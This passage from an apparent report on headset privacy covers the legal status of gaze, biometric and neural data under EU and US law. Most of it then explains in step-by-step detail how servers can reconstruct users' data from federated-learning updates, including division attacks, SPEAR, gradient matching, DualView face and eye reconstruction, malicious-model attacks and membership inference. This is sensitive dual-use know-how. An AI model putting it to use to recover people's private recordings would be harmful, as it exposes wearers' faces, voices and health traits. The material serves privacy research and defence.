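Data can count as health data even if nobody intends to identify anyone with them. If a company uses gaze to estimate whether a wearer has ADHD, the result is health data, even if the estimate is wrong. It is less clear whether the gaze recording was health data before anyone analysed it. In 2022, the EU's highest court interpreted the special categories broadly enough to include data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. Taken to its limit, this interpretation would make almost every headset recording sensitive, since a researcher can probably infer something about health from it. Courts will need to draw a line, and it seems sensible to start with how easily and reliably someone could make the inference.

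The classification affects which legal grounds a company can rely on. In the UK, which kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, Meta relies on legitimate interests to use transcripts and stored recordings from its glasses to improve its AI. That basis wouldn't be enough for special-category data. Meta asks for consent before using health information that wearers import from other apps, but its recordings can also capture a wearer mentioning an illness. Where the law requires explicit consent, Menéndez González and Bozkir doubt that switching on eye tracking in the settings is a clear enough statement.

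### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines more broadly than the GDPR does. The data don't have to uniquely identify anyone, so gaze, voice and pulse could all count.

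An employer that uses headsets for training can't use them to score how bored or anxious its staff are. It can probably use them to detect fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state and not an emotion. Arousal, which sensors measure better than specific emotions, is harder to classify. The Act includes "excitement" in its examples of emotions, but an employer might describe the same measurement as alertness.

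Copying a smile onto an avatar isn't emotion recognition under the Act, because the software only has to detect the movement. Using the smile to infer that the wearer is happy is emotion recognition. The same face-tracking data can support both uses, so an inspector would need to know what the app does with the data.

Emotion recognition remains legal outside work and education. The Act requires a game or shop that uses it to tell people, and set this rule to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, so their makers must assess and document them. Those duties were originally due to start on the same date, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

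### US state laws on bodies and brains

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a wearer's rights depend largely on where they live. The best-known biometric law, passed in Illinois in 2008, requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or scans of the iris, retina, hand or face geometry. People can sue companies that break it for $1,000 or more. FPF notes that the law doesn't explicitly cover eye tracking or behaviour, so a wearer could have a claim over an iris scan but not over a gaze recording that identifies them just as well.

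Keeping data on the device can also mean that the Illinois law doesn't apply to a company. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim over face and fingerprint unlocking on Apple devices. It reasoned that Apple neither possessed nor collected the data, because the data stayed on devices users controlled. The same reasoning would probably apply to iris unlocking on the Vision Pro.

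California's general privacy law, in force since 2020, is broader. It covers walking patterns that can identify someone, and it treats inferences a company draws to build a profile as personal information. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, covers health information that an algorithm infers from non-health data. That would include a guess that someone has a tremor, based on how they play a game.

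Several states have added rules for neural data, but they define the term differently.

| State | In force | What counts as neural data |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of brain or nerve activity, if meant for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of brain or nerve activity, but not inferences from other data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Measurements of brain or nerve activity, but not physical effects such as wider pupils |
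| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only |

An EEG headset fits most of these definitions, though Colorado's depends on the purpose. Meta's wristband is a borderline case because it measures muscle activity triggered by nerves, and Connecticut's definition seems to exclude it. A headset that estimates stress from the pupils or pulse falls outside the California and Montana definitions, even if it reveals more about the wearer's state of mind than a cheap EEG band. These laws regulate the kind of sensor more than what a company learns from it, so they have little effect on the headsets most people can buy.

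The largest biometric settlements haven't involved headsets. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition in Facebook photos. When authorities have intervened over headsets, it has mainly been for reasons other than biometrics. Germany's competition authority opened a case in 2020 because Meta required Quest owners to have a Facebook account, and Meta later dropped the requirement. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed to stop Meta from profiting from data about under-18s, including data from its virtual-reality products. Neither case tested whether a company may infer a wearer's health or identity from gaze or movement.

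## What the mathematics says an update hides and reveals

In *Barnett v. Apple*, the court reasoned that a company doesn't possess data that stay on a customer's own device. Federated learning keeps the data there during training too, so a thief who breaks into the company's server finds no archive of recordings, and the company has none to give a court. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing on data protection, likewise says that without a central store, one breach is very unlikely to expose all the personal data used to train a model.

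How much federated learning helps depends on how the company trained its models before. If it used to upload customers' recordings, it now holds much less data. If it trained only on paid volunteers in a laboratory, federated learning creates a new flow of information out of customers' homes.

### Data paths that bypass training

Federated learning does not protect live data. Apps with permission still receive gaze estimates and can log them, and other players can still record a user's avatar.

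The maker's own software can also make inferences on the headset. It could estimate the wearer's pulse from the eye cameras, infer that the wearer is stressed, and send only that inference to a server. The company would then learn the sensitive information even though the recording never left the device.

Federated training can even lead a headset to keep raw data longer. McMahan and colleagues assumed that devices would train while charging and on Wi-Fi, so a headset that now deletes eye images immediately would have to keep some of them until then, leaving more data for malware on the headset to find.

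The finished model also poses a privacy risk. Whoever holds it can apply it to people who took no part in training, and it may reveal something about those who did. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns in *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024) that the model can reveal information about participants even if the training process is completely protected.

### Whether federated learning widens inference

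Some critics think the technique makes matters worse. Mühlhoff points out in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination* that a company can sort people by health or wealth without knowing whose data trained its model, as long as the model works on anyone. He argues that promises of privacy make people more willing to contribute sensitive data, and that the company then uses the resulting model on everybody else. He calls this a violation of "predictive privacy".

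The part about strangers fits headsets well, since Jarin et al. and Nair et al. both predicted traits of people whose data they had left out of training. The part about willingness is weaker, since a survey by Bozkir et al. found little sign that people prefer storing data on the device to storing it in the app's cloud.

But a company has to persuade its own lawyers as well as wearers. The European Union briefing suggests that federated learning can help a company show that large-scale processing of sensitive data is proportionate. A legal department that would never approve uploading iris images or muscle signals might approve training on them on the device. That seems the most likely way for the widening to happen.

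It would happen more readily for some traits than others. Training needs correct labels as well as recordings, and a headset normally has no record of whether its wearer is depressed. A model that predicts purchases from pupil size would be easy to train this way, because the headset does have a record of whether the wearer bought the product they were looking at. For rarer labels, a company can already pay volunteers to answer a questionnaire, as researchers do.

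Mühlhoff also suspects that industry promotes differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models going, but he offers no evidence about motives. His argument is stronger as a case for regulating what models predict. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work already does this, because it applies regardless of how the maker trained the model.

### Recovering one input by division

The claim that a company receives "only updates" sounds reassuring until one works out what an update contains. A single neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds a number called the bias:

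z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The rest of the network turns z into a prediction, which has a loss L. Write δ for the rate at which the loss changes with z. Raising the bias slightly raises z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is δ. Raising w₁ slightly raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is δ · x₁. The other weights work the same way, and therefore

xⱼ = (gradient for wⱼ) / (gradient for b)

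Suppose a headset trains on one sample and the server receives, for one neuron, a bias gradient of 0.4 and weight gradients of (0.08, −0.2, 0.32). Dividing the weight gradients by 0.4 gives the neuron's exact input, x = (0.2, −0.5, 0.8). The server doesn't have to guess anything or know the sample's label.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Inverting Gradients* for any fully connected layer (one in which every neuron receives every input) that has biases, as long as at least one neuron's bias gradient is not zero. Leaving out the biases would help little, because the weight gradients would still be a multiple of the input, so the server could recover a picture except for its overall scale and sign.

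The result of the division depends on where the layer sits in the model. Image models usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Dividing at a later layer gives the features those filters produced, and the attacker still has to estimate the picture from them. A model that takes gaze directions or joint positions may begin with a fully connected layer, and dividing there recovers the gaze or joint data directly.

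Extra local training doesn't hide the data of a client with only one sample, x. Each plain gradient step changes the weights by cx and the bias by c, where c is a number that can differ from step to step. After 50 steps, the total change in the weights divided by the total change in the bias is still x.

### What a batch hides

Now add a second sample, x = (0.6, 0.1, −0.4), with a bias gradient of 0.1. The client sends the sums:

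bias gradient: 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

weight gradients: (0.08 + 0.06, −0.2 + 0.01, 0.32 − 0.04) = (0.14, −0.19, 0.28)

Division now gives (0.28, −0.38, 0.56), a mixture of 80% of the first sample and 20% of the second, in proportion to their bias gradients. If the client averages the gradients instead of adding them, the numerator and denominator both halve, so the result is the same.

This mixture is still close to the first sample, so the protection is uneven. A mixture can also lie outside the range of both samples. If the second bias gradient were −0.1, the shares would be 133% and −33%, and the result would be about (0.07, −0.70, 1.20).

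The shares always add up to 100%, so any input with the same value in every sample passes through the mixing unchanged. If the model also received the distance between the wearer's pupils, say 6.3 cm, the gradient for that input would be 0.4 · 6.3 + 0.1 · 6.3 = 3.15, and dividing by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 would return 6.3. This works for a batch of any size. All the samples in one client's batch may come from the same wearer, so mixing hides the wearer's fixed traits less well than data that changes from moment to moment.

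Other neurons in the layer mix the same two samples in different proportions. Each division gives a point on the straight line through the two samples, so the server learns the line. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, extend this to batches of any size, where the points lie on a flat surface through all the inputs whose dimension is at most one less than the number of samples. For ten eye images of 10,000 pixels each, the attacker has to search at most nine dimensions instead of 10,000. But in the two-sample case, these gradients fit any two distinct points on the line equally well, so the attacker needs more information to identify the real samples.

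### How attackers separate a batch

A common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), provides that clue. It outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. If a sample makes z negative, a slight change to the neuron's weights doesn't affect the loss, so the sample contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient.

Suppose a second neuron responds only to the second sample. Dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives that sample exactly, (0.6, 0.1, −0.4). The server has a copy of the model, so it can run the sample through the model, try each possible right answer until the gradients match, and work out that the sample contributed 0.1 to the first neuron's bias gradient. Subtracting the sample's share from the first neuron's gradients leaves 0.4 for the bias and (0.08, −0.2, 0.32) for the weights, and dividing again gives the first sample.

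Such neurons may be scarce. If each neuron responded to a random half of a batch of 20, only about one in 52,000 would respond to exactly one sample. Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, found a way to do without them. Let G be the table of weight gradients, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Then

G = D · X

where X has one sample in each row and D lists how strongly each sample affects each neuron. For a batch of b samples, the attack works as follows.

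1. The server measures the rank of G, which is the number of independent rows. It can't exceed b and normally equals it, so the server learns the batch size.
2. Standard algebra splits G into two factors, L · R. The real factors differ from these only by an unknown b × b table Q, with D = L · Q and X = Q⁻¹ · R. For 20 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this leaves 400 unknown numbers instead of 61,440.
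3. The server picks b − 1 rows of L at random and calculates the direction q that makes L · q zero in all of them. If one sample left all those neurons inactive, q is that sample's column of Q, apart from its scale.
4. A correct q makes about half of L · q zero, because ReLU blocks about half the entries in D. A wrong q makes far fewer of them zero, so the server discards it and draws again.
5. Once the server has b directions, the bias gradients supply their scales, and the server can calculate X.

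Dimitrov and colleagues exactly recovered 99% of batches of 20 images, typically in under three minutes each. With 200 neurons, success fell to 63% at 24 images, as more batches reached the limit of two billion random draws. The chance that a draw works is roughly b / 2ᵇ⁻¹ for a batch of b samples, or one in 2,000 for 16 samples and one in 670,000 for 25. For 100 samples it would be about one in 6 × 10²⁷, which looks like solid protection.

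It lasted about a year, until *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random draws with a guided search. The method starts from a random q and adjusts it to shrink the sum of the absolute values in L · q, which tends to push many of those values to zero. With 1,000 neurons in the layer, it recovered every batch of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100 and no batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150 and, using a different search routine, 77% of batches of 210. A wider layer makes the attack easier because each neuron provides another mixture of the same samples.

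*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) returns to dividing and subtracting. Real neurons don't respond at random, and some respond only to unusual samples. Each sample the server subtracts can leave another neuron with only one unknown sample, which the server can then recover. With 1,000 neurons and an unaltered model, the attack recovered 95% of samples from batches of 128 ImageNet photographs, but only 17.5% from batches of 256.

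Recovery also varied a lot with the data. At 128 samples, it was 67% for one set of small photographs and 2% for handwritten digits. The paper's summary, which gives 94% to 100% for image batches of up to 128, fits only two of its seven image collections. The attack used networks with random starting weights, and the researchers haven't yet extended it to clients that take several local steps.

Unusual samples were recovered first. On a headset, data from a stumble or a sudden fright could therefore be easier to recover than data from a minute of ordinary looking around.

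### More local steps

Clients in federated averaging take many steps before reporting, which seems as if it should scramble the data further. In the first layer, though, the inputs stay the same while the weights change. After E plain gradient steps on the whole batch, with learning rate η, the change in the weights is

−η · (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_E) · X

There is still only one X, so the rank can't exceed the number of samples, even if each pass uses smaller batches. In the earlier example, the client with 300 samples that took 150 steps would send a change of rank 300 at most.

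Local steps do blur the pattern of zeros, because a neuron may respond to a sample at one step and not at the next. In tests on clients with 20 images, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 98% of batches after 20 steps and 90% after 50. Bakarsky and colleagues recovered 92% of batches of 150 after 75 steps, though they accepted slightly imperfect copies in this test.

These exact methods would fail on a client with thousands of samples or a network without ReLU, but approximate ones may still work. Bouros and Liavas use the flat surface to guide a search for the inputs, without relying on ReLU. For vision transformers, another type of image network, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports that mixing weakens reconstruction considerably at 16 and 32 images but doesn't eliminate it.

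### Why there is no general limit

No theorem can limit what every federated update reveals, because an update from a client with one sample can reveal that sample completely. Requiring large batches isn't enough, since the update would still reveal an input that never changes. A theorem could also exclude such inputs, along with neurons that respond to a single sample, but wearers can't check whether these conditions hold, and a malicious server can break them. When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi altered the model's biases so that more neurons responded to few samples, they recovered over 90% of the samples in many batches of several hundred.

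The size of an update roughly limits how much data it can contain. A layer with 614,400 weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes up about 2.5 megabytes. Its update is too small to contain an hour of uncompressed video but easily large enough for a face or a voiceprint.

Researchers have proved narrower limits, but these apply only to particular methods. One result caps the number of samples an attacker can recover when each must be alone at some neuron from the start. The cascade gets past that cap because subtracting the samples already recovered isolates new ones. A defence tested only against known attacks may likewise fail against a new one. Keeping just the sign of each gradient entry, or only the largest 1% of entries, had seemed to stop reconstruction. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, then trained a network to reconstruct images from such altered gradients, and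 it did much better than earlier attacks. Their attacker had a large set of similar images to learn from, as a headset maker probably would.

Regulators' advice partly reflects this. The European Union briefing warns companies not to assume that updates are anonymous, but also expects that reconstruction "in most cases may not be possible". The mathematics supports the warning better than the expectation, because whether reconstruction is possible depends on the batch size, the network and the attacker. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) tells companies to assess these risks and add other protections where they find them.

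Suppose a server's operator suspects that a client holds one of two recordings. If the client trains on all its data in a single step, nothing in the update is random, so the operator can compute the update that each recording would produce and see which one matches. This identifies the recording with certainty unless the two updates are identical. To prevent this for every pair of recordings, the client or server has to add randomness, and differential privacy specifies how much.

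## Experiments reconstructing users' data from updates

Without candidate recordings to test against a client's update, a server's operator can start with a made-up recording and adjust it until the update it produces matches the client's. This method, called gradient matching, produced the first practical reconstructions of training data, and many later attacks build on it.

### How gradient matching works

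The attacker knows the model's weights and the gradient g that the client sent, and proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker fills a dummy input x′ with random numbers.
2. The attacker runs x′ through the model and computes the gradient it would have produced.
3. The attacker measures the mismatch between that gradient and g.
4. The attacker works out how a small change to each number in x′ would affect the mismatch, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces it.
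5. The attacker returns to step 2, usually thousands of times.

The quantity to minimise is

‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖² + λ · R(x′)

The first term is the squared difference between the two gradients, summed over all the weights, and y′ is the label (the right answer) for x′. The second term, R, penalises implausible inputs, with a strength set by λ. For images, R is often the total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth pictures over speckled ones.

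In a simple example, a model with one weight, w = 2, predicts w · x. A client has the input x = 0.8, and the correct output is 1. With the loss ½(2x − 1)², the gradient is (2x − 1) · x, so the client sends 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.48. An attacker who knows the correct output and starts from a guess of 0.5 gets a gradient of 0. Raising the guess to 0.6 gives 0.12, 0.7 gives 0.28, and 0.8 gives 0.48, which matches. But an attacker who starts from 0 ends up at −0.3, which also gives 0.48. If x is the brightness of a pixel, it can't be negative, and a suitable regularizer R would rule out −0.3. A real model has many more weights to match, so fewer wrong inputs fit, but a large batch adds more unknowns.

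Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe how the method developed. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues recovered batches of up to eight small images from simple networks, without using R. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues found how to read the label of a single image directly from the gradient. *Inverting Gradients*, from the same year, replaced the squared difference with

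1 − ⟨∇L(x′, y′), g⟩ / (‖∇L(x′, y′)‖ · ‖g‖)

which compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. With total variation added, it could recover one high-resolution photograph, or small images from batches of up to 100. In 2021, Yin and colleagues improved the high-resolution results by making several attempts and favouring reconstructions that agreed with one another. Cost wasn't much of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues estimated that attacking a batch of small images took about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

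### Faces and eyes from a gaze model

In *PrivatEyes*, Elfares, Reisert and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to headset use. They simulated federated training of models that estimate gaze from images of people's eyes or faces, with each client holding one person's images, and then tried to reconstruct what those people looked like. Two of the datasets contain face and eye images of the same 15 people, and a third contains infrared images of 32 people, taken with a camera close to the eye, much like a headset's.

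Their attack, DualView, doesn't match gradients directly. It first trains an image generator on public pictures, either faces of 1,474 people or eyes of 22. A second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator improves until it can fool that network. The attacker then takes the model a client has returned and adjusts the generated pictures to reduce a weighted sum of three losses. For faces, this is

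10 · realism + 6 · gaze + 4 · appearance

The gaze loss measures how well the client's model estimates gaze on the generated pictures. The client has trained that model on one person's data, so it should work best on pictures that resemble that person. The attacker repeats the reconstruction with each round's update, using the earlier reconstructions as a guide.

The researchers compared an attacker who sees each client's updates with one who sees only the combined model after each round. In the second case, a cryptographic protocol hides the individual updates.

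| Images | People recognised, individual updates | People recognised, combined models only | Gaze error, individual updates | Gaze error, combined models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8.1° | 10.6° |
| Eyes, ordinary camera | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 7.8° | 10.1° |
| Eyes, close infrared camera | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 2.0° | 6.7° |

On the face images, appearance leaked far more than gaze direction. Judges' average similarity rating was 83% with individual updates and 7% without them, while the gaze error differed by only 2.5 degrees. But the software that measured gaze in the reconstructed faces was wrong by 6.2 degrees on average, so it couldn't have detected a very accurate reconstruction. For the infrared images, the software's own error was 0.8 degrees, and the difference between gaze errors of 2.0 and 6.7 degrees is much clearer. An attack on a headset's eye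 cameras might therefore reveal both what the wearer's eyes look like and where the wearer was looking.

Sixty people judged the reconstructions. The researchers picked 120 images at random and showed each to three judges, who said whether it showed the same person as the original, rated the similarity and matched reconstructions to the people in the study. The published counts cover 62 sets of images (15 + 15 + 32) under three training methods, which would require at least 186 reconstructions. The paper doesn't explain why this is more than the 120 images judged.

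If people can recognise someone in a reconstruction, the leak is real. Their failure to do so doesn't rule out a leak, because software might still recognise the person, as Vimalkanth and Mitra found with lensless images that look meaningless to people. Elfares and colleagues considered using recognition software but chose human judges to avoid bias.

The groups were small, and every client took part in all ten rounds. Combining updates from only 15 clients hides each person's data less than combining thousands would, so the zeros are more reassuring. But a server that saw individual updates had ten from each person, whereas a large deployment would choose different clients each round. Choosing each wearer less often may not help much, since most of the reconstruction quality came from the earliest updates.

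Having a lot of data didn't protect the clients either. The 15 people contributed 213,659 images, about 14,000 each, but each client's images all showed the same person.

### Speech

Li, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, applied gradient matching to a model that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop". Each simulated client took one training step on a single one-second clip, and the attacker saw the resulting gradient.

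Speech models usually receive a table of numbers computed from the sound, so the attacker has to recover the table and then turn it back into sound. The researchers tried two kinds of table. A mel-spectrogram lists how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) condense the same information into a description of the spectrum's overall shape.

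Across 400 clips, speaker-recognition software accepted 90.5% of the reconstructions from mel-spectrograms as the original speaker, but only 2.5% of those from MFCCs. On an automatic measure of intelligibility, where 1 is best, the reconstructions from mel-spectrograms averaged 0.80 and those from MFCCs averaged 0.43.

Treating MFCCs as a defence would be risky. When the researchers skipped the attack and converted the true MFCCs back into sound, intelligibility was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.81 for true mel-spectrograms. The coefficients still contained the speech, but the search failed to find them. A better search might succeed. When a client trains on one clip, the server can normally divide gradients to calculate the exact 12,544 values that enter the model's first fully connected layer. These would give the attacker a much better starting point than random numbers.

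The 90.5% also somewhat overstates how well the attack would identify people, because the software compared each reconstruction with the recording it came from, which has the same word and background noise. An attacker trying to identify an unknown speaker would have to match the reconstruction to a different recording of that person, which would be harder. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the audio to learn the spoken command in this case, because the command is the label and can be read from the gradient. The reconstruction mainly adds the speaker's voice.

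### Signals that change over time

Gaze, head position and pulse are time series, or sequences of readings. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct time series from models that forecast electricity use and air quality. For electricity, they tried to recover both parts of each sample: a day of past readings and a day of future readings for the model to predict. A model that learned to predict a headset wearer's next eye or head position would train on data of the same form.

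The attacker in this experiment was an honest-but-curious server that also had other data from the same sources, and clients took one training step on one to four samples. TS-Inverse uses that data to train a network that estimates the likely range of the readings from the gradient, then adjusts a dummy sequence to fit both the gradient and the range. Penalizing total variation, which helps with images, made the reconstructed readings worse because real readings can change abruptly. TS-Inverse instead penalizes departures from a daily cycle or a steady trend.

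The researchers scored the reconstructions from 0 (perfect) to 2, where 0.1 means readings are off by roughly a tenth. With one sample, reconstructions of past readings from a fully connected network were almost exact, and errors for a simple convolutional network were below 0.02 on all four datasets. A more complex convolutional network, which randomly switches off some of its neurons during training, gave errors of 0.10 to 0.51. With four samples, that network's error on one electricity dataset was 0.52 without the extra penalties and 0.12 with the best combination of them. The researchers found that combination by comparing the reconstructions with the true readings, which a real attacker couldn't do.

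The attack recovered less from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary. When the whole model was recurrent, the attack recovered the general trend of the data but not the detail. The trend alone could still reveal too much, for example if it shows a wearer's heart rate rising during a conversation.

None of these experiments recovered a pulse wave, a brain recording or the path of someone's gaze over time. DualView recovered gaze directions in images, but not their order. Meijer and colleagues knew of no other study that had tried gradient inversion on time series of any kind. Body signals may still not be safe, because gradient matching can adjust any numbers a model takes in. A pulse might even be easier to recover than gaze, because heartbeats repeat fairly regularly and an attacker could use that regularity the way TS-Inverse uses the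 daily cycle.

### The case against the early attacks

Researchers soon asked whether the early image attacks would work outside the laboratory. Huang and colleagues found that the attacker in the *Inverting Gradients* experiments had two pieces of information that clients don't have to share.

Batch normalisation is a common step that rescales the numbers inside a network using their average and spread across the batch. The attacker's software received these statistics for the private batch. When it had to estimate them instead, reconstructions of 16 small images lost detail, and the reconstruction of a single high-resolution photograph became unrecognisable.

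The other was the labels. An attacker can often tell which categories appear in a batch but not how many images belong to each. With ten categories, any batch of 16 images must repeat some labels. Reconstructions got worse when the attacker had to work out the labels too. A gaze model predicts directions rather than categories, so the usual method for inferring labels doesn't carry over directly.

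Even so, Huang and colleagues concluded that batches smaller than 32 are unsafe against the strongest attack. Their results don't suggest that the attack stops working at 32. They tested defences with batches of 1, 16 and 32, giving the attacker both pieces of information, and without a defence the average reconstruction was as good at 32 as at 16.

They also tested a defence proposed by Zhu and colleagues, which sets the smallest 70% of gradient entries to zero. Images were still recognisable when 90% of entries were zeroed. Stopping the attack seemed to require zeroing 99.9%, which cut the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%. Zeroing 90% and also scrambling the training images made reconstructions from batches of 32 almost unrecognisable and lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

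*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested a setup closer to normal practice. The researchers all worked at NVIDIA, which makes software for federated training, and used that software to simulate nine hospitals training a model on chest X-rays. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 images each and trained in batches of four or eight. The ninth had one image and took one step. Batch-normalisation statistics changed during training, as they usually do.

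*Inverting Gradients* failed even against the ninth hospital. The researchers then built a stronger attack that tracked the changing statistics and started from an average chest X-ray. Starting there makes any result look like an X-ray, so they counted a leak only if the reconstruction was closer to a real training image than the average X-ray was. By that test, only the ninth hospital's data leaked. Late in training, reconstructions for the other hospitals looked convincing, but none matched a real patient's X-ray.

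This is good evidence that the attacks of the time needed unusual conditions, but weaker evidence that updates are safe, because it tests one family of attacks on one kind of network. Later methods that reconstruct data exactly recovered batches of more than 100 images from fully connected networks, and some still worked after dozens of local training steps.

### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can go further by altering the model it sends to clients. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) review these attacks and argue that they are either easy to notice or unlikely to work in practice.

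The crudest attacks insert a fully connected layer at the front of the network, where dividing one gradient by another recovers the input. Client software with a fixed model design would report an error or ignore the extra layer. Other attacks keep the design but set the early filters to pass images through unchanged, which a client can detect by inspecting the weights.

SEER, an attack that Garov and colleagues published in 2024, is harder to spot. The server trains the altered model together with a secret decoder, so the weights look like the result of ordinary training. It can pull one image out of a batch of 512. Earlier attacks tried to isolate an image by choosing a narrow band of some property, such as brightness, and hoping that exactly one image fell within it. With M images and M equally likely bands, the chance of that is

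(1 − 1/M)^(M − 1)

which is about 37% for large batches. SEER looks for the darkest image in the batch instead, and barring ties there is always exactly one. It isolates a single image more than 90% of the time.

Wang and Li point out that this relies on batch normalisation, which makes how the network processes each image depend on the others in the batch. Many newer networks normalise each image separately. Several local training steps would also overwrite the server's careful changes, and SEER weakens considerably after five rounds of single-step training. Their conclusion seems right for this attack, but only clients whose models and training meet those conditions are protected.

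They also propose a check that clients run before normal training. The client takes five practice steps on 128 of its own samples and watches for abnormal changes in the layers that attackers usually target. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, but would be slower on a headset. The detailed detection results in the main text don't include SEER and cover only one attack, which an older check already catches. There is no measured rate of false alarms.

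A more basic limitation is that a dishonest headset maker could leave the check out of the headset's software. It would be more useful against an intruder who controls only the server, or when a developer trains a model through client software that someone else wrote.

### Reconstructions an attacker can verify

Unlike researchers, a real attacker doesn't have the original data to compare with a reconstruction. A realistic result is little evidence of accuracy, since DualView's failed reconstructions were also convincing faces. If the reconstruction consists of joint positions or gaze coordinates, the attacker can't even judge by eye whether it looks plausible.

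*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents an attack that can confirm its own results. A malicious server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron responds only to records above its own threshold. Rescaling the weight gradients of two neighbouring neurons and subtracting one from the other leaves the contribution of the records between their thresholds. If only one record lies between them, dividing this result by the matching difference in bias gradients gives the record exactly.

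To check whether only one record lies between two thresholds, the server changes the model's later weights and requests another update. Suppose the record is (0.2, −0.5, 0.8) and its contribution is scaled by 0.4 in the first round and 0.3 in the second. The server gets (0.08, −0.2, 0.32) and then (0.06, −0.15, 0.24), which point in the same direction because only one record contributed. If a second record, (0.6, 0.1, −0.4), lies between the same thresholds and is scaled by 0.1 and then 0.2, the server gets (0.14, −0.19, 0.28) and then (0.18, −0.13, 0.16). The change in direction shows that more than one record contributed, so the server places more thresholds between the two records.

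In the main test, a client held 2,048 records from a US income survey. The attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds and had confirmed them by the twelfth. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when the attacker knew how close together the records were. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart. The researchers also tested activity data from smartphone motion sensors, which is closer to what a headset collects. Again, their attack needed no more than half as many rounds as the earlier one to confirm its results.

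The main experiments assume that each client trains on all its data in a single step and doesn't inspect the model. A client that did inspect it would easily notice a thousand neurons with identical weights. The server also has to reach the same client repeatedly before the client's data changes, which is less likely on a headset that keeps recording.

### Comparing the conditions

The table sets out the conditions behind each result. "Batch statistics" are the averages and spreads used in batch normalisation.

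| Study | Batch size | Local steps per update | What the attacker has besides the model and update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Up to 8 | 1 | Nothing | Accurate small images |
| *Inverting Gradients* | Up to 100 small images, or 1 large | 1 | Labels and batch statistics | Recovered images |
| Huang and colleagues | 1, 16 or 32 | 1 | Labels and batch statistics, or neither | Much worse without them |
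| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 1, 4 or 8 | 1 to 128 | Batch statistics and an average X-ray | Leak only with one image and one step |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Nothing | 90.5% or 2.5% accepted as the speaker |
| Elfares and colleagues | Not stated | Local training in each of ten rounds | Public face or eye images | Everyone recognised from individual updates |
| Meijer and colleagues | 1 to 4 | 1 | Similar data | Nearly exact for one sample in simple networks |
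| SEER | Up to 512 | 1 | An altered model and similar images | One image isolated from most batches |
| Diana and colleagues | 2,048 | 1 | An altered model and the range of the data | Every record recovered and confirmed |

Large batches no longer seem to offer much protection against a malicious server. Taking many local training steps before sending an update, as federated averaging normally does, seems to protect better, because most of these attacks assume a single step. The main exception is DualView, which worked on the data most like a headset's.

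It tested for something different from the hospital experiment, in which clients with more than one image didn't leak, so the two results only seem to contradict each other. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover a particular X-ray. A hospital's X-rays come from many patients, so a blend of them identifies nobody. Elfares and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recognise the person behind the update. A headset usually has one main wearer, and a blend of thousands of pictures of the same eyes still looks like that wearer's eyes.

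## Experiments inferring membership and personal traits from updates

DualView identified people without recovering any particular photograph of them. Attackers who only want to know whether a wearer has an accent, or whether a certain recording was in the training data, may not need to reconstruct anything. Averaging over many samples can spoil a reconstruction but still leave enough information to answer a yes-or-no question.

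### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as a leaked voice message, tries to tell whether a model was trained on it. Training usually lowers a model's loss more on its training records than on similar records left out of training, so a low loss suggests membership. Suppose a speech recogniser gives the correct word a probability of 0.98 for one clip and 0.60 for another. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which gives 0.02 and 0.51, so the attacker would guess that the first clip was in the training data.

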